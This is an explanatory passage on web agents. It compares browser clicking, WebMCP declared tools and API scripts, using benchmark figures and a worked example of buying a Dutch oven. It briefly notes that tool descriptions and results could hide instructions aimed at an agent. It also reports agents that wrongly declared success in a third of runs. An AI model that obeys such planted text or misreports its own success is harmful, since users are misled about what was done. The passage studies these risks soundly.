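Browsing and code also fail on different tasks. Of 330 ServiceNow tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 only with code and 51 only with the browser. Choosing the better method every time would have solved 89.1%. When the model had both methods and chose for itself, it solved 72.1%, no better than with either alone. It used the browser for 82% of its actions, including 30 to 50 actions to filter a list, which a few API calls could have done. Claude Opus 4.6 chose better and solved 83.0%.

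### Tools that a site declares

WebMCP is a proposal, begun by Microsoft and Google staff, for websites to list the actions available to agents. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates it with a page for booking consultations. The page registers a function called "bookSlot", with a description and four required inputs (date, time, name and email address). An agent calls the function with those values instead of operating the calendar.

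The function runs inside the open page and uses the user's logged-in session. According to Brosset (2026), the browser sits between the page and the agent. It translates the page's functions into the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to AI models, and can enforce security rules.

WebMCP is still experimental. Chrome for Developers (2026) announced a public trial on 9 June, starting with Chrome 149. *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that by September it also worked in ChatGPT's built-in browser. Nabors notes that the proposal is a draft from a community group and is not on the standards track. Its commands had changed several times that year. Nabors also reports that users of Microsoft's Edge have to switch WebMCP on through a hidden setting, but the unofficial guide *WebMCP* lists a public trial for Edge. *WebMCP in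 2026* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that Firefox and Safari had made no commitment by late August.

None of these sources measures whether WebMCP makes agents more successful. The iPad order suggests that much will depend on how completely a site describes itself, although a WebMCP agent can still click when a tool is missing. Agents also have to use the tools properly. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), agents on desktop software could use both the screen and ready-made tools, and they used the tools in six kinds of task. Tools helped a model that reasons at length in four of the six, and hurt a model that doesn't in four. The second model often ignored the tools or got their names wrong, and it wrongly declared success in 33.0% of runs, compared with 21.7% for the first.

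### The Dutch oven, with and without clicks

Suppose the light green 5.5-quart pot costs $380 at the first shop and $395 at the second. The table shows how many steps an agent needs if it makes no mistakes and takes one action per step. The second column applies if both shops declare tools for searching by size and colour, adding to the basket and reading the basket. The third applies if both offer an API with the same functions and the agent already has the documentation and access.

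| Part of the task | Clicking | Declared tools | Script using APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the pot and its price at the first shop | 6 | 2 | 1, for both shops |
| Do the same at the second shop | 6 | 2 | – |
| Return to the first shop and add the pot | 2 | 2 | 1, including the check |
| Check the basket | 1 | 1 | – |
| Report to the user | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 3 |

The six clicking steps at each shop are opening the site, closing the cookie notice, searching, opening the product, choosing the colour and choosing the size. With declared tools, the agent still has to open each shop's site, because the tools are part of the page.

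If every step succeeded 98% of the time, the agent would succeed in 72% of attempts by clicking, 85% with declared tools and 94% with a script. The real gap could be smaller, since a script packs several decisions into one step and a single mistake can make both prices wrong. An agent also rarely starts with everything it needs. In Song and colleagues' sample, tasks that APIs could solve needed an average of 2.1 calls, but the API agent averaged 7.8 steps over the whole benchmark, most of which went to looking up documentation, fixing errors and checking results.

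Code can also prevent the error in which the shop resets the colour to white. If the search tool requires a colour, the agent has to send "light green" with the request, and the shop returns the price of that pot. If the colour is optional and the agent leaves it out, the shop may return the price of its default colour, and the agent would then make the same mistake.

### Objections and replies

Most websites offer agents no such interface. Song and colleagues give Amazon as an example of a site without a shopping API. Before the Chrome trial began, WebMCP was used in about 0.000% of page loads, according to web-platform-dx's *navigator.modelContext*. An agent can still use tools where they exist and click everywhere else, as Song and colleagues' best agent did. Coverage could also grow quickly through companies that run many sites. Southern (2026), in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions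 Inside Websites*, reports that Shopify, which hosts online shops, is adding WebMCP to its products. Until coverage grows, scripts that the agent writes for the page are more practical, because they don't require the site's owner to provide an interface.

Site owners may not want agents, as Amazon's disputes show, and an owner who blocks agents has no reason to write tools for them. But declared tools give willing owners some control. A shop could offer tools for searching and filling a basket while leaving payment to the customer. The Chromium proposal *Intent to Experiment* predicts that owners will automate the tasks most valuable to them, which may not be the ones users most want. A shop, for example, has little reason to provide a tool that makes comparing prices easy.

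Declared tools don't remove the risk of malicious text either. Google's demonstration page presents them as safer than reading the page, but a tool's description and results are also text from the site and could contain instructions aimed at the agent.

A more serious problem is that code can miss things a person would notice. A shopper who clicks through to the basket may see that an item can't be returned or won't arrive for six weeks, while a script receives only the fields it requested. Code can also report success when nothing has happened. On ServiceNow, an agent using the browser switched to another user's account in two clicks. When agents tried to do this through the API, the server reported success, but the switch never took effect because it depended on cookies in the browser.

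Supporters of WebMCP reply that the user stays on the page, can watch what happens and can be asked to confirm. But the demonstration's booking function doesn't ask for confirmation itself. It is labelled as an action that changes something, and the browser or agent has to respond to that label. For other kinds of code, the agent can read the result back from the site afterwards. Ianta and Stroulia's OdoBot makes a similar check as it works, comparing the requests the browser sends with those from recorded successful runs. This can confirm that an order was sent, but not that the user would have accepted the delivery date.

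The ServiceNow researchers checked every request that changed data and found that unintended changes were rare with both the browser and the API. This is some evidence that using code is not especially risky, but their tasks ran in test environments, without the delivery terms and sales conditions of a real shop. For the Dutch oven, an agent could use code to find and compare the pots, then open the basket in the browser and show it to the user before anyone pays.
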